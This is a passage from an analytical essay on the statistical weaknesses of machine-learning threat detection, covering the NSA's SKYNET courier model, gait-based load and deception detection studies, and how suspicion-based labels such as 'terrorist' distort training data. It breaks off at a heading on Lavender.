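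Defenders of large-scale screening reply that flagged passengers can be checked again. If a second check also detects 90 per cent of threats, has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and uses unrelated evidence, it will reduce the 50,000 harmless passengers flagged to 500 and keep about 40 of the 45 threats. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010) describes an early version of this argument, which Jensen and colleagues made in 2003. Their second round averaged each person's score with the scores of the people linked to them, and it reduced false positives without losing true ones. The study drew its scores at random from assumed distributions, so the result depends on how closely real errors resemble those distributions. If both rounds rely on the same spurious feature, the second will tend to repeat the mistakes of the first.

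### SKYNET

The best-documented case of learning from so few people is SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). It searched Pakistani phone records for people whose movements and calls resembled those of couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The technical details come from NSA slides dated June 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015).

The analysts had seven known couriers, each represented by a phone number and a SIM card. They derived 80 features from phone records, including measures of travel. For comparison, they drew 100,000 phones at random from about 55 million that had appeared in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, and assumed that all 100,000 were harmless. This assumption has little effect on the false alarm rate, because even if Pakistan had 1,000 unknown couriers, the sample would contain only about two.

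Their first detector averaged the couriers' features into a typical profile and scored other phones by how closely they resembled it. To find half the couriers, it had to flag 20 per cent of the harmless phones. In initial experiments, the false alarm and miss rates had both been between 10 and 20 per cent. The analysts noted that performance was much worse against the new comparison group, which excluded phones seen outside the two countries and phones from the NSA's closest allies. If the earlier group had included many such phones, some of the detector's apparent accuracy may have come from identifying who lived in Pakistan.

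They then trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a phone's data, such as whether the phone connected to more than a certain number of masts, and the forest combines the trees' results into one score. The analysts held out each courier in turn, trained the model on the other six and tested it on the one left out. With the threshold set so that the model missed half the couriers, the false alarm rate was 0.18 per cent, equivalent to about 99,000 of the 55 million phones.

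| Method | False alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | Equivalent among 55 million phones | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 (expected) |
| Average courier profile, all features | 20% | 11 million | Not given |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest, extra cases added | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

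The false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent is uncertain because the threshold depends on the scores of only seven couriers. A 50 per cent miss rate presumably puts the threshold near the fourth-ranked courier's score, so a different courier in that position could have produced a very different false alarm rate. With a fixed threshold, about 180 false alarms among 100,000 phones would be enough for a good estimate. The miss rate is also very uncertain. If the model found four of the seven couriers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from 10 to 82 per cent.

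Coincidence is a smaller danger with 80 features than with 100,000. If each feature were a yes-or-no trait shared by 30 per cent of people, only 0.02 features would be expected to fit all seven couriers by luck. But a forest can combine features. The 80 traits form 3,160 pairs, and 51 per cent of people would have at least one trait from any given pair, so about 28 rules of the form "has at least one of these two traits" would fit all seven couriers by luck. Holding out each courier guards against this if the couriers were unconnected. According to one slide, the courier "groups mostly stay together" when the analysts cluster phones by all 80 features. If some of the seven worked together, a held-out courier's associates were still in the training data, which made him easier to find than a stranger.

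### The extra couriers

To get more training data, the analysts searched the agency's intelligence reports for the word "courier" and collected the phone numbers in them. They kept only the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns in SmartTracker, the programme's tool for analysing journeys. With these phones added, the false alarm rate at a 50 per cent miss rate fell to 0.008 per cent, or about 4,400 phones.

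If analysts choose extra training cases by their travel, the model learns to look for travel. Suppose that the reports mentioned 200 phones and that 60 of them made unusual journeys, compared with 1 in 100 phones in the whole population. Unusual journeys are then 30 times as common among the 200 as in the population. If the analysts keep only the 60, unusual journeys become 100 times as common among the extra cases, although the analysts have learned nothing new about couriers. Any courier whose trips looked ordinary was among the 140 discarded phones, so the model never learns from one.

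Travel is a plausible cue to a courier's work. Couriers have to travel, and the known couriers' phones connected to more masts than a typical phone did. The analysts apparently had evidence beyond the phone records too, since a second presentation, which The Intercept published on the same day, maps a courier's route "as described by the targets". But traders, drivers and reporters also make long, regular trips, and the filter would have exaggerated how well travel separates couriers from them.

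The fall to 0.008 per cent is hard to interpret because the slides do not specify which phones the analysts held out in this second test, only that the extra phones went into the training data. If the test still used the original seven couriers, the improvement is real but limited, because the fourth courier's score was now lower than those of about eight harmless phones, down from about 180. If the extra phones also served as test cases, part of the improvement was automatic, because the model had learned to find unusual travellers and the analysts had chosen these people for unusual travel. Some of the extra phones might also have belonged to the original seven, since reports about couriers would naturally mention them. In that case, the model would have been trained on data from a courier it was then tested on.

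Adding the extra phones lowered the false alarm rate, but another measure in the slides, mean reciprocal rank, got worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by each test case's position in the ranking, so it depends mostly on the very top places. The two changes could both be genuine if the best-placed courier slipped a few places while those in the middle rose. However, the closing slide combines the second model's lower false alarm rate with a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10, which is the first model's figure.

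Finally, the analysts scored all 55 million phones. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were already under surveillance, against 0.64 expected by chance, and the analysts concluded that they were on the right track. This is the best evidence in the slides that the model had found something, since it doesn't depend on seven people, but it is less clear what the model had found. An expected 0.64 in 500 implies that about 70,000 of the 55 million phones were already under surveillance, a far larger group than al-Qaeda's couriers. According to The Intercept (2015), the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency. And if the NSA had put some of the 21 phones under surveillance because of their travel, the overlap is partly due to the model and the NSA selecting phones for the same reason.

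### Ahmad Zaidan and the ranked list

One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the highest-scoring person who had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. This is a narrower claim than the one in *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017), which reports that SKYNET gave him the highest probability of anyone. The slide also labels him a member of al-Qaeda and gives his number on a terrorism watchlist, so he must have been on that list before the analysts wrote the slide. The Intercept inferred that the government already had a file on him.

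Zaidan denied belonging to al-Qaeda. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militants, and in The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015) he described journalists as go-betweens who have to reach everybody. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) objected to treating a reporter's legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism. The NSA declined to explain the listing, and the slides contain no evidence for it.

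If Zaidan was only a journalist, as he said, his score shows a weakness that the false alarm rate could not have revealed. Suppose that 100 people in Pakistan regularly travelled to meet militants for a newspaper or a broadcaster. A random sample of 100,000 phones from 55 million would contain, on average, 0.18 of them. The model would most likely have been trained and tested without a single example of a harmless person who lived like that. The innocent people who most resemble the threat are therefore rare in the data, as the known cases are. A second round that averaged his score with his contacts' scores, as Jensen and colleagues proposed, might well have made matters worse, given who his contacts were.

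The most quoted criticism of SKYNET came from Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* reported that he told Ars Technica the NSA's assessment of the model's fit was "completely bullshit" if the agency was testing the model on the records it had trained on. The slides describe holding out each courier in the first experiment, so this objection would not apply there, but it may apply to the second. Ball told SC Magazine, more mildly, that the random forest is a good algorithm but the training data are insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation is inadequate. That criticism does not depend on whether the NSA reused records, and the confidence interval and the missing journalists both support it.

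Others questioned whether the errors had the consequences that news reports implied. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins asked in The Guardian whether anyone had used SKYNET's output to choose targets, and suggests that such analysis was more likely one source of intelligence among several. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that he expected human analysts to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". The second NSA presentation partly supports this view. It lists the courier models alongside handwritten criteria, such as frequent changes of handset, and includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises the travel reports.

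The slides show analysts examining the top 100 and the top 500. They don't indicate that the NSA ever treated 99,000 people as terrorists, which is the number a threshold would flag if someone applied it to everybody. They also don't connect a score to a drone strike. Critics cite former NSA director Michael Hayden's remark that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was not describing this model.

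Whether the precision was acceptable depends on that use. If Pakistan had 100 unknown couriers, the second model at its stated error rates would flag 50 of them and 4,400 harmless phones, so one flag in 89 would be right. Choosing phones at random would find one courier per 550,000 phones, so the list would be a great help to an analyst looking for leads. The same list would be indefensible as grounds for killing someone. *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* notes that a false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent would be exceptionally good for a spam filter. Spam is common, so nearly everything the filter caught would be spam, and a mistake would mean only that someone missed an email.

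### Detecting anomalies and manufacturing cases

An agency with too few known cases can use an anomaly detector, which learns what ordinary records look like and flags those that differ. Because the detector does not train on known attackers, it cannot learn a trait that a few of them happened to share. But most unusual people are harmless, and the detector has no information about which unusual traits indicate a threat. *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) makes this objection to searches that start from the data, arguing that they may turn up something unexpected but that it is very hard to establish how relevant the pattern is. Without known cases, an agency also cannot measure what share of threats the detector misses.

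Coincidences can cause errors when a system flags people, as well as during training. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) considers a system that monitors 1,000 attributes, each of which looks suspicious in 0.5 per cent of innocent people by chance. The probability that an innocent person matches 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. But if the system flags a match on any 15 of the 1,000, false alerts are much more likely. The average innocent person matches five attributes, and about 0.023 per cent match 15 or more, which gives 226 false alerts in a city of a million. Pollanen argues that anomaly detection faces the same problem.

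He treats a system as unreliable once it is nearly certain to flag at least one innocent person, which seems too strict. A list of 226 innocent people and 20 real attackers would be far better than anything in the passenger example. His calculation is more useful as a warning about evidence. An official who sees 15 suspicious matches in one file may think they can't be a coincidence, even though hundreds of files like it occur by chance.

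Developers can also create synthetic cases. They might turn seven couriers into 700 by making slightly altered copies or by blending the records of two couriers at a time. This balances the classes, but any trait that all seven shared by chance will generally appear in all 700, so n in the formula is still 7.

Simulation can add information when someone understands the threat independently of the known cases. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research*, developers of systems that watch for biological attacks insert artificial epidemics into health data, then measure how quickly the system detects them and how many false positives it raises. Epidemiologists know from natural outbreaks how diseases spread, so they can say what such an epidemic should look like. But nobody has a comparable theory of how a future attacker books a flight, so the designer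 of a simulated attacker has to assume his habits, and a model that detects him has only recovered those assumptions.

Examples are easier to obtain when the threat is a physical object. An agency can pack a real pistol into a thousand suitcases and X-ray each one, without waiting to catch smugglers. It can also pay volunteers to walk past a camera with a weight under their coats. This would produce as many cases as the agency could afford, but all of them would show people acting on instructions. Unless other volunteers walked the same route without the weight, the model could learn to recognise signs of staging instead of signs of a hidden weight.

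## Gait: what threat detectors learn from the way people walk

A camera or radar can record the way people walk from far away and without their cooperation, which makes gait attractive to armies and border agencies. Researchers have run several experiments in which volunteers carry hidden weights, hoping to detect danger from the way a person walks.

Gait systems do three jobs, and success at one is little evidence of success at another. They can identify a person by matching their walk to a stored recording, detect a load such as explosives under a coat, or infer that someone intends to deceive or attack.

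A load changes gait mechanically. A leg with 15 pounds strapped to the ankle takes more effort to swing, so its steps tend to differ in length or timing from those of the other leg. The size of the difference depends on the weight and the walker, but the extra mass acts on the leg regardless of what the person is thinking.

Intent has no such direct effect on gait. The usual argument is that people who plan harm are nervous or secretive, and that such people move differently. Even if both claims are true, the link between intent and gait weakens at each step. Suppose that 60 per cent of attackers are nervous, compared with 20 per cent of other travellers. Suppose also that 60 per cent of nervous people walk stiffly, compared with 20 per cent of calm people. Then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 44 per cent of attackers walk stiffly, as do 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 28 per cent of other travellers. Attackers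 are three times as likely as other travellers to be nervous, but only about 1.6 times as likely to walk stiffly.

Inferring an attack from gait by way of a heavy load also takes two steps, from gait to load and from load to attack, and the second is unreliable because most people carrying heavy loads are harmless. But a load affects gait mechanically, so the link between them can be much stronger than the link between nervousness and gait.

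### Identifying a person

In the early 2000s, the Pentagon financed a radar at the Georgia Institute of Technology that recognised people by their walk. The Associated Press (2003) reported that the radar was right 80 to 95 per cent of the time and that its "gait signatures" might be used in a planned antiterrorist surveillance system. According to Vision Systems Design's *Gait-recognition technology could identify humans at a distance*, the aim was to identify people up to 500 feet away, day or night, in any weather.

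Some identification systems have since come into use. In 2025 a European court accepted combined analysis of gait and body structure as forensic evidence for the first time, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers map emotional signatures in gait as footstep biometrics gain momentum*. A cybersecurity centre in Fredericton, Canada, controls access with sensors that measure pressure underfoot. Vargas (2026), in *AI security cameras may soon recognize your walk*, describes a new system for use when the face on camera is blurred, blocked or too small.

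A recent competition in footstep recognition drew 23 teams. The winning system had an equal error rate of 10.77 per cent, meaning that it can be set to wrongly accept 10.77 per cent of impostors and wrongly reject the same share of genuine users. Biometric Update notes that many footstep systems still perform poorly when people change their shoes. This suggests that the systems have partly learned to recognise the shoe.

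Cătrună, Cosma and Rădoi (2024), in *The Paradox of Motion*, tested whether gait models rely on movement at all. They studied models that receive only a skeleton, a set of 18 points marking the joints in each frame of video. A skeleton leaves out clothing and background, which a model could otherwise use instead of motion. They trained a model on single skeletons, with no information about how one frame led to the next. When they averaged its results over all the frames of a walk, it identified people correctly 57.49 per cent of the time on CASIA-B, a standard collection of laboratory recordings. The best skeleton models that use movement reach about 82.5 per cent. On footage from street cameras, the single-skeleton model scored 28.19 per cent, better than two of the three full gait models in the study.

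The researchers also argue that gait models exploit a person's position in the frame, but the evidence for this is mixed. When they moved every skeleton to the centre of its frame, average accuracy on CASIA-B fell from about 68 to 50 per cent, but this also removed the walker's speed and bounce, which are real parts of a gait. Shifting the whole walk at once preserves both. It lowered one model's accuracy from about 80 to 65 per cent but raised another's from about 67 to 76. The single-skeleton result is harder to dispute, because a still pose contains height and limb proportions but no motion.

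Height and build are fair cues for identifying people, because they are traits of the person, but they would be a hazard in a threat classifier. If most known attackers in the training data were tall young men, the model could learn to flag tall young men, and its developers might believe it was detecting something distinctive in how attackers move.

### Detecting a load

Greneker, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, later proposed the radar as a bomb detector in *Very low cost stand-off suicide bomber detection system using human gait analysis* (2005). Greneker built a roughly 35-pound mock explosive vest from water pipes and took radar measurements of a volunteer wearing it. The test illustrates the idea, but one volunteer and one vest are too few to estimate an error rate.

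Several years later the US Army Research Laboratory still lacked enough recordings to measure one. Tahmoush and Silvious (2011), in *Gait Variations in Human Micro-Doppler*, simulated radar signals from the recorded movements of 20 men and 20 women and concluded that normal walking can vary widely. They also published radar images in which a loaded walker looked different from an unloaded one, but the images show two different people, so the load may account for only part of the difference. The researchers thought detection should be feasible.

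Another Army team studied recordings of real attackers. According to The Economist's *If looks could kill* (2008), Frank Morelli's group at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland used videos that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had posted online. Software tracked points such as knees and elbows, and the team related these movements to what happened next, such as someone throwing a bomb. The system could reportedly pick out a person in a crowd who was carrying a hidden package as heavy as a large explosives belt. The Army planned to use it at checkpoints, on vehicles and around embassies. The article presents this as information about people's intentions, although detecting a hidden package reveals a load rather than an intention. It gives no error rates.

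The videos eased the shortage of known cases, but they probably differed from ordinary footage in many ways besides the threat. Insurgents chose what to film and which films to publish. Many of the people in them were presumably young men filmed on rough ground with a hand-held camera, some carrying rifles or expecting to be shot at. Tracking joints removes the colour of the ground from the data, but rough ground also changes people's steps, and the camera's height changes where the joints appear. If the harmless examples came from an American street, a model could separate the two groups by terrain, age or camera angle. The risk would be smaller if the team compared the moments before an attack with other moments in the same video, which the article's description doesn't rule out.

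### The Maryland experiment

Comparing each person with themselves removes many of these differences. Researchers at the University of Maryland did this in 2006, and their work illustrates the confounds that can remain. The US Navy funded their gait research, and a company hoped to add it to a radar product for detecting suicide bombers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Walking like a Bomber* (2007).

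Webb, Ran and Chellappa, in *Detection of Humans Carrying Concealed Objects*, filmed seven people from the side, with and without a 15-pound weight on the ankle. They took one row of pixels at about knee height from every frame and stacked the rows, so that the legs traced two crossing curves. The crossings gave the length and duration of each step. Odd-numbered steps belong to one leg and even-numbered steps to the other, so the researchers averaged each set and computed

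asymmetry = 100 × (odd − even) / (odd + even)

ignoring the sign. They did this for step length and for step time and added the two results. The total averaged 3.3 per cent without the weight and 11.7 per cent with it.

Everyone walked unloaded first, so by the loaded walks they were more tired and more used to the camera. Order seemed to matter. In a test with a 10-pound weight, all three participants walked less evenly on their second loaded walk than on their first, and the researchers suggested fatigue as a possible reason. A few minutes of walking seems unlikely to account for most of the difference at 15 pounds, since tiredness affects both legs, but randomizing the order would have settled the question without extra work.

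The researchers filmed three of the seven participants outdoors and the other four in a lobby. This difference in location is less serious than in the two-site clips, because each person walked with and without the weight at the same place, so the site could not reveal which walks were loaded. At a new indoor location, two participants walked unevenly without any weight. The researchers discarded these recordings and filmed again, and the new data "came out as expected". Something about the place, the camera or the people had made unloaded walkers look loaded. A deployed system would be exposed to such conditions too and would raise false alarms.

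Three of the 14 unloaded walks that remained also looked odd. For two of them, the researchers removed the first or last two steps, which were unlike the rest. This barely changed the average, which fell from 3.3 to 3.1 per cent, but it matters much more for false alarms. Each person normally made two unloaded walks per session, so the discarded set presumably contained four. A detector that flagged every unloaded walk the researchers found odd would have had these false alarm rates:

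| Unloaded walks counted | Flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All, including the discarded recordings | 7 of 18 | 39% |
| Without the discarded recordings | 3 of 14 | 21% |
| After trimming steps as well | 1 of 14 | 7% |

The numbers are too small to estimate a real rate, but they show how much the apparent rate depends on decisions the researchers made after seeing which walks looked wrong.

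The one remaining odd walk came from a university employee who had spent a long day standing and moving around. In a separate test, two people carried weights around the waist and also walked slowly on purpose. One man's slow walk closely resembled his walk with 25 pounds. Webb and colleagues replied that this is not a problem if a person's normal gait does not change, but they state in their introduction that people walk differently from day to day and within a single day.

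### Better evidence about loads

The strongest recent evidence that gait carries information about a load comes from research on workplace injuries. *Gait-Based Hand Load Estimation via Deep Latent Variable Models with Auxiliary Information* (Gao, Lim and Chung, 2025) used recordings of 22 people carrying boxes of 10, 20, 30 and 50 pounds along a corridor at their own pace. Each person carried each box in four ways, such as in one hand or in front with both. The 16 loaded walks were in random order, with two-minute rests between them, so fatigue and practice could not vary systematically with the weight, whereas in Maryland they could.

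The researchers tested the model on each person in turn after training it on the others. Its estimates were off by 5.7 pounds on average when it had a recording of that person walking without a load. A simpler version without that recording was off by 8.0 pounds. Always guessing the same weight would give an average error of at least 12.5 pounds for these four weights, so the walks of people outside the training data contained usable information about the load.

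The task would be harder at a checkpoint. The participants wore 12 motion sensors and carried the boxes openly. The model estimated the weight of a box but did not detect whether someone was carrying one. Guards would also have no recording of a stranger's ordinary walk, so the error of 8.0 pounds is the more relevant figure.

### Inferring intent

Randhavane, Bhattacharya and colleagues made the best-known attempt to detect deception from gait in their 2019 paper, *The Liar's Walk*. They recruited 162 people on a university campus and randomly assigned each to a "natural" or a "deceptive" group. Every participant walked across a lobby to a chair, picked up an object, carried it to a stranger, exchanged it for a package, took the package back to the chair and left. Two cameras recorded the task as four separate walks.

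Random assignment is a strength because it should make height, fitness and personal habits similar in the two groups, apart from chance. Both groups also walked in the same lobby in front of the same cameras, and the researchers reduced each video to a skeleton of standard size, which removed clothing and background. But the two groups had different experiences after they arrived, and random assignment does not balance those.

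| What differed | Natural group | Deceptive group | Walks it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | An ordinary errand | Keep the package secret from onlookers | All four |
| Object | A stack of computer science papers | A big roll of money | Mainly the second, when it was in the hand |
| Place of the object | On top of the chair | Under the chair | Mainly the first and second |
| Stranger's appearance | Hood down | Hood up, with sunglasses | Any walk after the participant noticed |

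The experiment produced 589 videos. The researchers dropped 33 in which the software had tracked the body badly. They mirrored the other 556 and shifted them in time, turning each into four, for a total of 2,224 recordings. They trained a neural network on a random 80 per cent of these, and it classified 88.41 per cent of the test recordings correctly.

The copies make that figure hard to interpret. Each test recording had three near-duplicates, and the chance that at least one of them was in the training set was 1 − 0.2³, or about 99 per cent. A network could therefore do well by memorizing individual walks. The researchers also tested the network on people who did not appear in the training data. Accuracy was 85.06 per cent, so memorization of individuals explains little of the result.

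Testing the network on new participants does not protect against the differences in the table. Suppose the network had learned only to detect a hand in a pocket. A roll of money may fit in a pocket but a stack of papers will not, so the rule would work just as well on new participants, who were given the same objects. Testing on new people can expose a feature that belongs to an individual, such as a habit of swinging one arm, but not one that the experiment produced in everyone in one group. The deceptive group did put their hands in their pockets more often. They also looked around more, as one might expect of people who had just been told that nobody must notice them.

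However, the object in the hand cannot fully explain the network's 85 per cent accuracy, because the object differed only on the second walk, which supplied 564 of the 2,224 recordings. A network that classified all of those correctly and labelled the rest "deceptive", the more common label, would be about 66 per cent accurate. The network must therefore have used something in the other walks too.

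The most likely source is the instruction to be secretive, which applied throughout. In one sense this is the deception the researchers set out to create, but if it is the source, the label means that an experimenter told someone to avoid notice. The participants, whose average age was 20, knew they were in an experiment and may have acted out what they thought furtive people do. Someone carrying a month's rent in cash past a hooded stranger might walk in much the same way. The researchers could have narrowed the possibilities by giving both groups the same papers, chair and stranger and changing only the instruction, or by reporting accuracy for each walk separately.

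Randhavane and colleagues call the results preliminary. They note that the stakes were lower than in real life, and recommend using other evidence before anyone labels a walk deceptive. Threats are so rare among air passengers that an error rate near 15 per cent would make almost every flag wrong.

In a second experiment with a more natural task, Alghowinem, Caldwell and colleagues (*The Walk of Guilt*, 2024) told 49 people they were in a study of job interviews. They gave 16 of them written instructions to steal a phone, 16 to consider stealing it but decide against it, and 17 not to steal it. Everyone then walked down and up a staircase to sign an attendance sheet, while four webcams, a microphone and a wristband recorded them. Because the walk had an innocent purpose for all of them, they were less likely to be acting than the participants in the lobby.

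The abstract reports accuracy of up to 88 per cent and an average of 60 per cent. The higher figure is seven correct answers out of eight, from the eight participants for whom every sensor worked. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to nearly 100 per cent. It is also the highest of 66 accuracy figures the researchers obtained with different combinations of sensors and methods. When they combined the sensors in the same way for all 33 people they classified, and filled in the missing data with zeros, accuracy was between 51.5 and 54.5 per cent, close to guessing.

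One method reached 78.8 per cent on all 33, but only 51.5 per cent with a different type of classifier. The 33 also exclude everyone who had only considered the theft. A border officer has to assess those people too, and telling them apart from people who will act is presumably the hardest part of reading intent.

Some better evidence links deception to movement. Alghowinem and colleagues cite an experiment in which 90 people in motion-capture suits lied or told the truth about a game and a theft, and a model classified 82 per cent of them correctly. The movements appeared to reflect guilt independently of other emotions. But the participants were sitting and answering questions, so the result is weak evidence that a camera could pick out a liar among passers-by.

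### Who would bear the errors

The Maryland researchers reasoned that if a person's odd and even steps differ significantly, "some external force is altering the gait". A limp also produces this difference, and so can arthritis in one hip, an artificial leg, a stroke, a twisted ankle or a sleeping child carried on one arm. Uneven steps can be both a genuine cue to a weight on one leg and a proxy for disability.

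Suppose a detector flags 1 per cent of harmless people who walk evenly and 60 per cent of those who limp. If 300 of 10,000 harmless travellers at a station limp, the detector will flag 180 of them and 97 of the other 9,700. People who limp would then be 3 per cent of the travellers but 65 per cent of the false alarms. A trial with healthy volunteers would have measured only the 1 per cent rate. Uneven steps, like short steps before a public holiday, would be an even weaker cue where more harmless people show them, such as at the entrance to a hospital.

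Medical research confirms that illness and injury affect gait signals, as loads do. Georgia Tech's *Radar Shows Promise for Detecting Concussions in Athletes and Soldiers* (2011) describes how the institute that measured the mock explosive vest later used a simple radar to look for brain injuries, by having people walk a short distance while reciting the months backwards. The MIT Technology Review article mentions work on detecting Parkinson's disease early from gait. It also describes how Chellappa's team built a database of normal movements, covering various body types and speeds, to compare walkers against. The gait of someone with Parkinson's may fall outside any range built from people without the disease.

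These experiments included few people who could have revealed the problem. Gao and colleagues used data from people screened for back injuries and chronic pain, which makes sense for a study of lifting but leaves out many of the people who pass through an airport. Randhavane and colleagues list disability, age, gender and culture among the factors to consider in future work. *Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Hand Load Estimation* (2025) found that models' accuracy in estimating a load differed substantially between men and women, and that the gap widened when the training data had a less even mix of the sexes. A redesigned model narrowed the gap and was more accurate overall, so better methods can remove some of these errors.

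A system could avoid flagging a man for his limp by comparing his gait with how he usually walks. Gao and colleagues got better results when they used each person's unloaded walk, which suggests that this would help. But the system would have to recognise him and keep a record of his walk, which could reveal a medical condition. The alternative is to stop him repeatedly. At a military checkpoint, where the alert would mean a possible suicide bomber, a stop could be dangerous as well as humiliating.

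Anxious people face a similar risk from systems that infer intent. Judee Burgoon, who researched automated behaviour recognition for the US Defense Department, warned that passengers from repressive countries are typically more anxious near security officials and often move rigidly as a result, according to The Economist. She expected this to cause many false positives and was adjusting her software for people from about 15 cultures. If fear of officials is more common among people from certain countries, stiff movement can be a proxy for nationality. That would weaken supporters' argument that such systems avoid racial profiling because they study only behaviour.

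Anxiety is also hard to label. In research that Biometric Update described in April 2026, a team altered the swing of the arms and legs in recordings of neutral walks, and observers' judgements of the walker's emotion shifted predictably. This is good evidence about what makes a walk look angry, sad or fearful, but it does not show that people who walk that way feel those emotions. A model trained on observers' judgements would therefore learn to find people who look afraid, whether or not they are.

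## When the label records suspicion instead of threat

The customs office in the parcel example had an unusually good label because an officer had opened every parcel in the collection. Agencies that look for dangerous people seldom have one as good. Their label is usually an arrest, a tip-off, a watchlist entry or an analyst's judgement, each of which records that somebody suspected a person. A model trained on such a label learns to predict suspicion, and it can do so accurately while revealing very little about danger.

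At a hypothetical airport, passengers on the north and south arrival routes are equally likely to carry contraband. Officers search passengers on the north route ten times as often, choosing people at random within each route and finding any contraband they carry. The developer labels everyone caught as a smuggler and everyone else as harmless.

| | North route | South route |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 100,000 | 100,000 |
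| Carrying contraband | 100 | 100 |
| Searched | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Labelled as smugglers | 20 | 2 |

A model trained on these labels will rate north-route passengers as ten times as risky. The association between route and label will hold in a held-out test, because the same officers searched those passengers at the same rates. It will also hold for next year's passengers as long as the officers keep their habits, so a developer who looks only for associations that fade in use will miss it. The developer needs evidence about contraband to discover that the route is spurious in relation to it.

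The airport has such evidence, because officers found contraband on 1 in 1,000 of the people they searched on each route. But this comparison is fair only because they searched at random. Real officers pick people who look suspicious, and they may apply different standards on the two routes. A search also can't show what a traveller will do next year, so an agency that looks for future attackers may count arrests instead, as the American programme for detecting suspicious behaviour at airports did.

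Sometimes people use a feature to assign the label. Yee (2024), in *Construct Validity in Automated Counter-Terrorism Analysis*, cites research by Sarah Shoker on how the Obama administration counted drone strike deaths before 2012. Officials routinely left men and boys of "military age" out of collateral damage figures, which counted them as combatants by default. If a developer trained a classifier on such records, sex and age would predict the label almost perfectly, even on held-out cases.

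### Yee's argument about the word "terrorist"

Yee, a philosopher at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, thinks the category itself is at fault. His targets are models that pick out unknown terrorists or forecast attacks. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To find members of a class, a model needs a definition of the class that is precise enough to label data.
2. Governments and scholars have no agreed definition of "terrorist", and choosing one takes value judgements as well as facts.
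3. Models of terrorism do not agree well with one another, even when they share a definition.
4. The meaning of the word changes, so a model may stop measuring what its users intend.
5. Errors can kill innocent people.
6. Agencies should therefore use machine learning, at most, to identify particular people already deemed terrorists.

Yee calls the problems in steps 2, 3 and 4 failures of construct legitimacy, criterion validity and construct validity.

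The evidence for step 2 is strong. A review of more than 100 definitions of terrorism found at most one common element, the production of violence. A widely used database counts only attacks by non-state actors, although in the Democratic Republic of Congo state forces killed civilians in nearly twice as many instances as other groups did. A 2014 Saudi law classed calls for atheist thought as terrorism. American authorities have arrested people for intending to give medical aid to members of al-Qaeda. If two allies pooled such labels, their training data could put an atheist and a would-be medic in the same class as a bomber. Two people can agree on every fact about a violent act and still disagree about whether it was terrorism. Yee contrasts the term with height, which anyone can check with a tape measure.

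Step 3 has weaker support. Yee compares a model that was 95 per cent accurate with another whose false positive rate reached 21 per cent, and treats the gap as a sign that such models do not cohere. But the first predicted the type of weapon used in an attack and the second predicted where attacks would happen, so their error rates could differ widely even if both models were sound. His stronger evidence is that unknown perpetrators committed nearly half of the attacks that the database records for 2002 to 2019, since no model can learn what those people were like.

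For step 4, Yee imagines a model trained on how people used the word "terrorism" during the French Revolution, when it meant violence by the state. The model would miss most of what people now call terrorism. The use of a label can also change suddenly. If a government adds a political movement to its list of banned organisations, thousands of people acquire a new label without doing anything different.

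### Would a narrower label be enough?

An agency could reply that it does not need the word "terrorist", because it could train a model to find people who have carried messages for a certain commander, or who have bought large amounts of a controlled chemical without a licence. Disagreement between governments about terrorism would not affect either label. Yee concedes much of this. He accepts narrow uses of the term, such as for al-Qaeda operatives proven to have committed violent acts, and allows that a system may be permissible if it is isolated from other agencies' definitions. His argument is still good against the broad label, but with these concessions it does not rule out every classifier that searches for unknown members of a group, and Step 6 goes further than the steps before it.

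Even a narrow label has to record a fact that someone has established. "Courier" is much narrower than "terrorist", but the NSA's analysts found their extra couriers for SKYNET by searching reports for the word, so the label partly recorded how other analysts had described people.

A second reply is that people disagree mainly about borderline cases, so a developer could train only on clear ones. Yee himself remarks that nearly everyone would call Osama bin Laden a terrorist without needing a theory of terrorism. But he argues that a model that looks for further terrorists does need a theory, because someone has to label its data rigorously. This seems too strong, since a person who can recognise clear cases can also label them. Verhelst and colleagues raised a more serious difficulty, which is that attackers may have little in common. Yee cites a study of data from 1968 to 2002 that found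 essentially no robust correlation between terrorism and poverty, inequality or unemployment. Other researchers have found that ethnic and religious diversity and state repression predict membership of terrorist groups, though that finding is disputed too. A model trained only on undisputed cases could therefore learn how the authorities caught those terrorists.

The use that Yee permits, identifying particular people, has the same problem. A face recognition system can find a man who is on a watchlist, but his place on the list is also a label, and it may be wrong. Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera bureau chief, was on such a list. Yee also reports that Nexus 7, a tool the US military used to track known individuals and groups in Iraq and Afghanistan, was at best 70 per cent accurate. Identifying particular people does have one clear advantage, because an official can check the claim against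 evidence about that person instead of evidence about people who resemble him.

### Lavender

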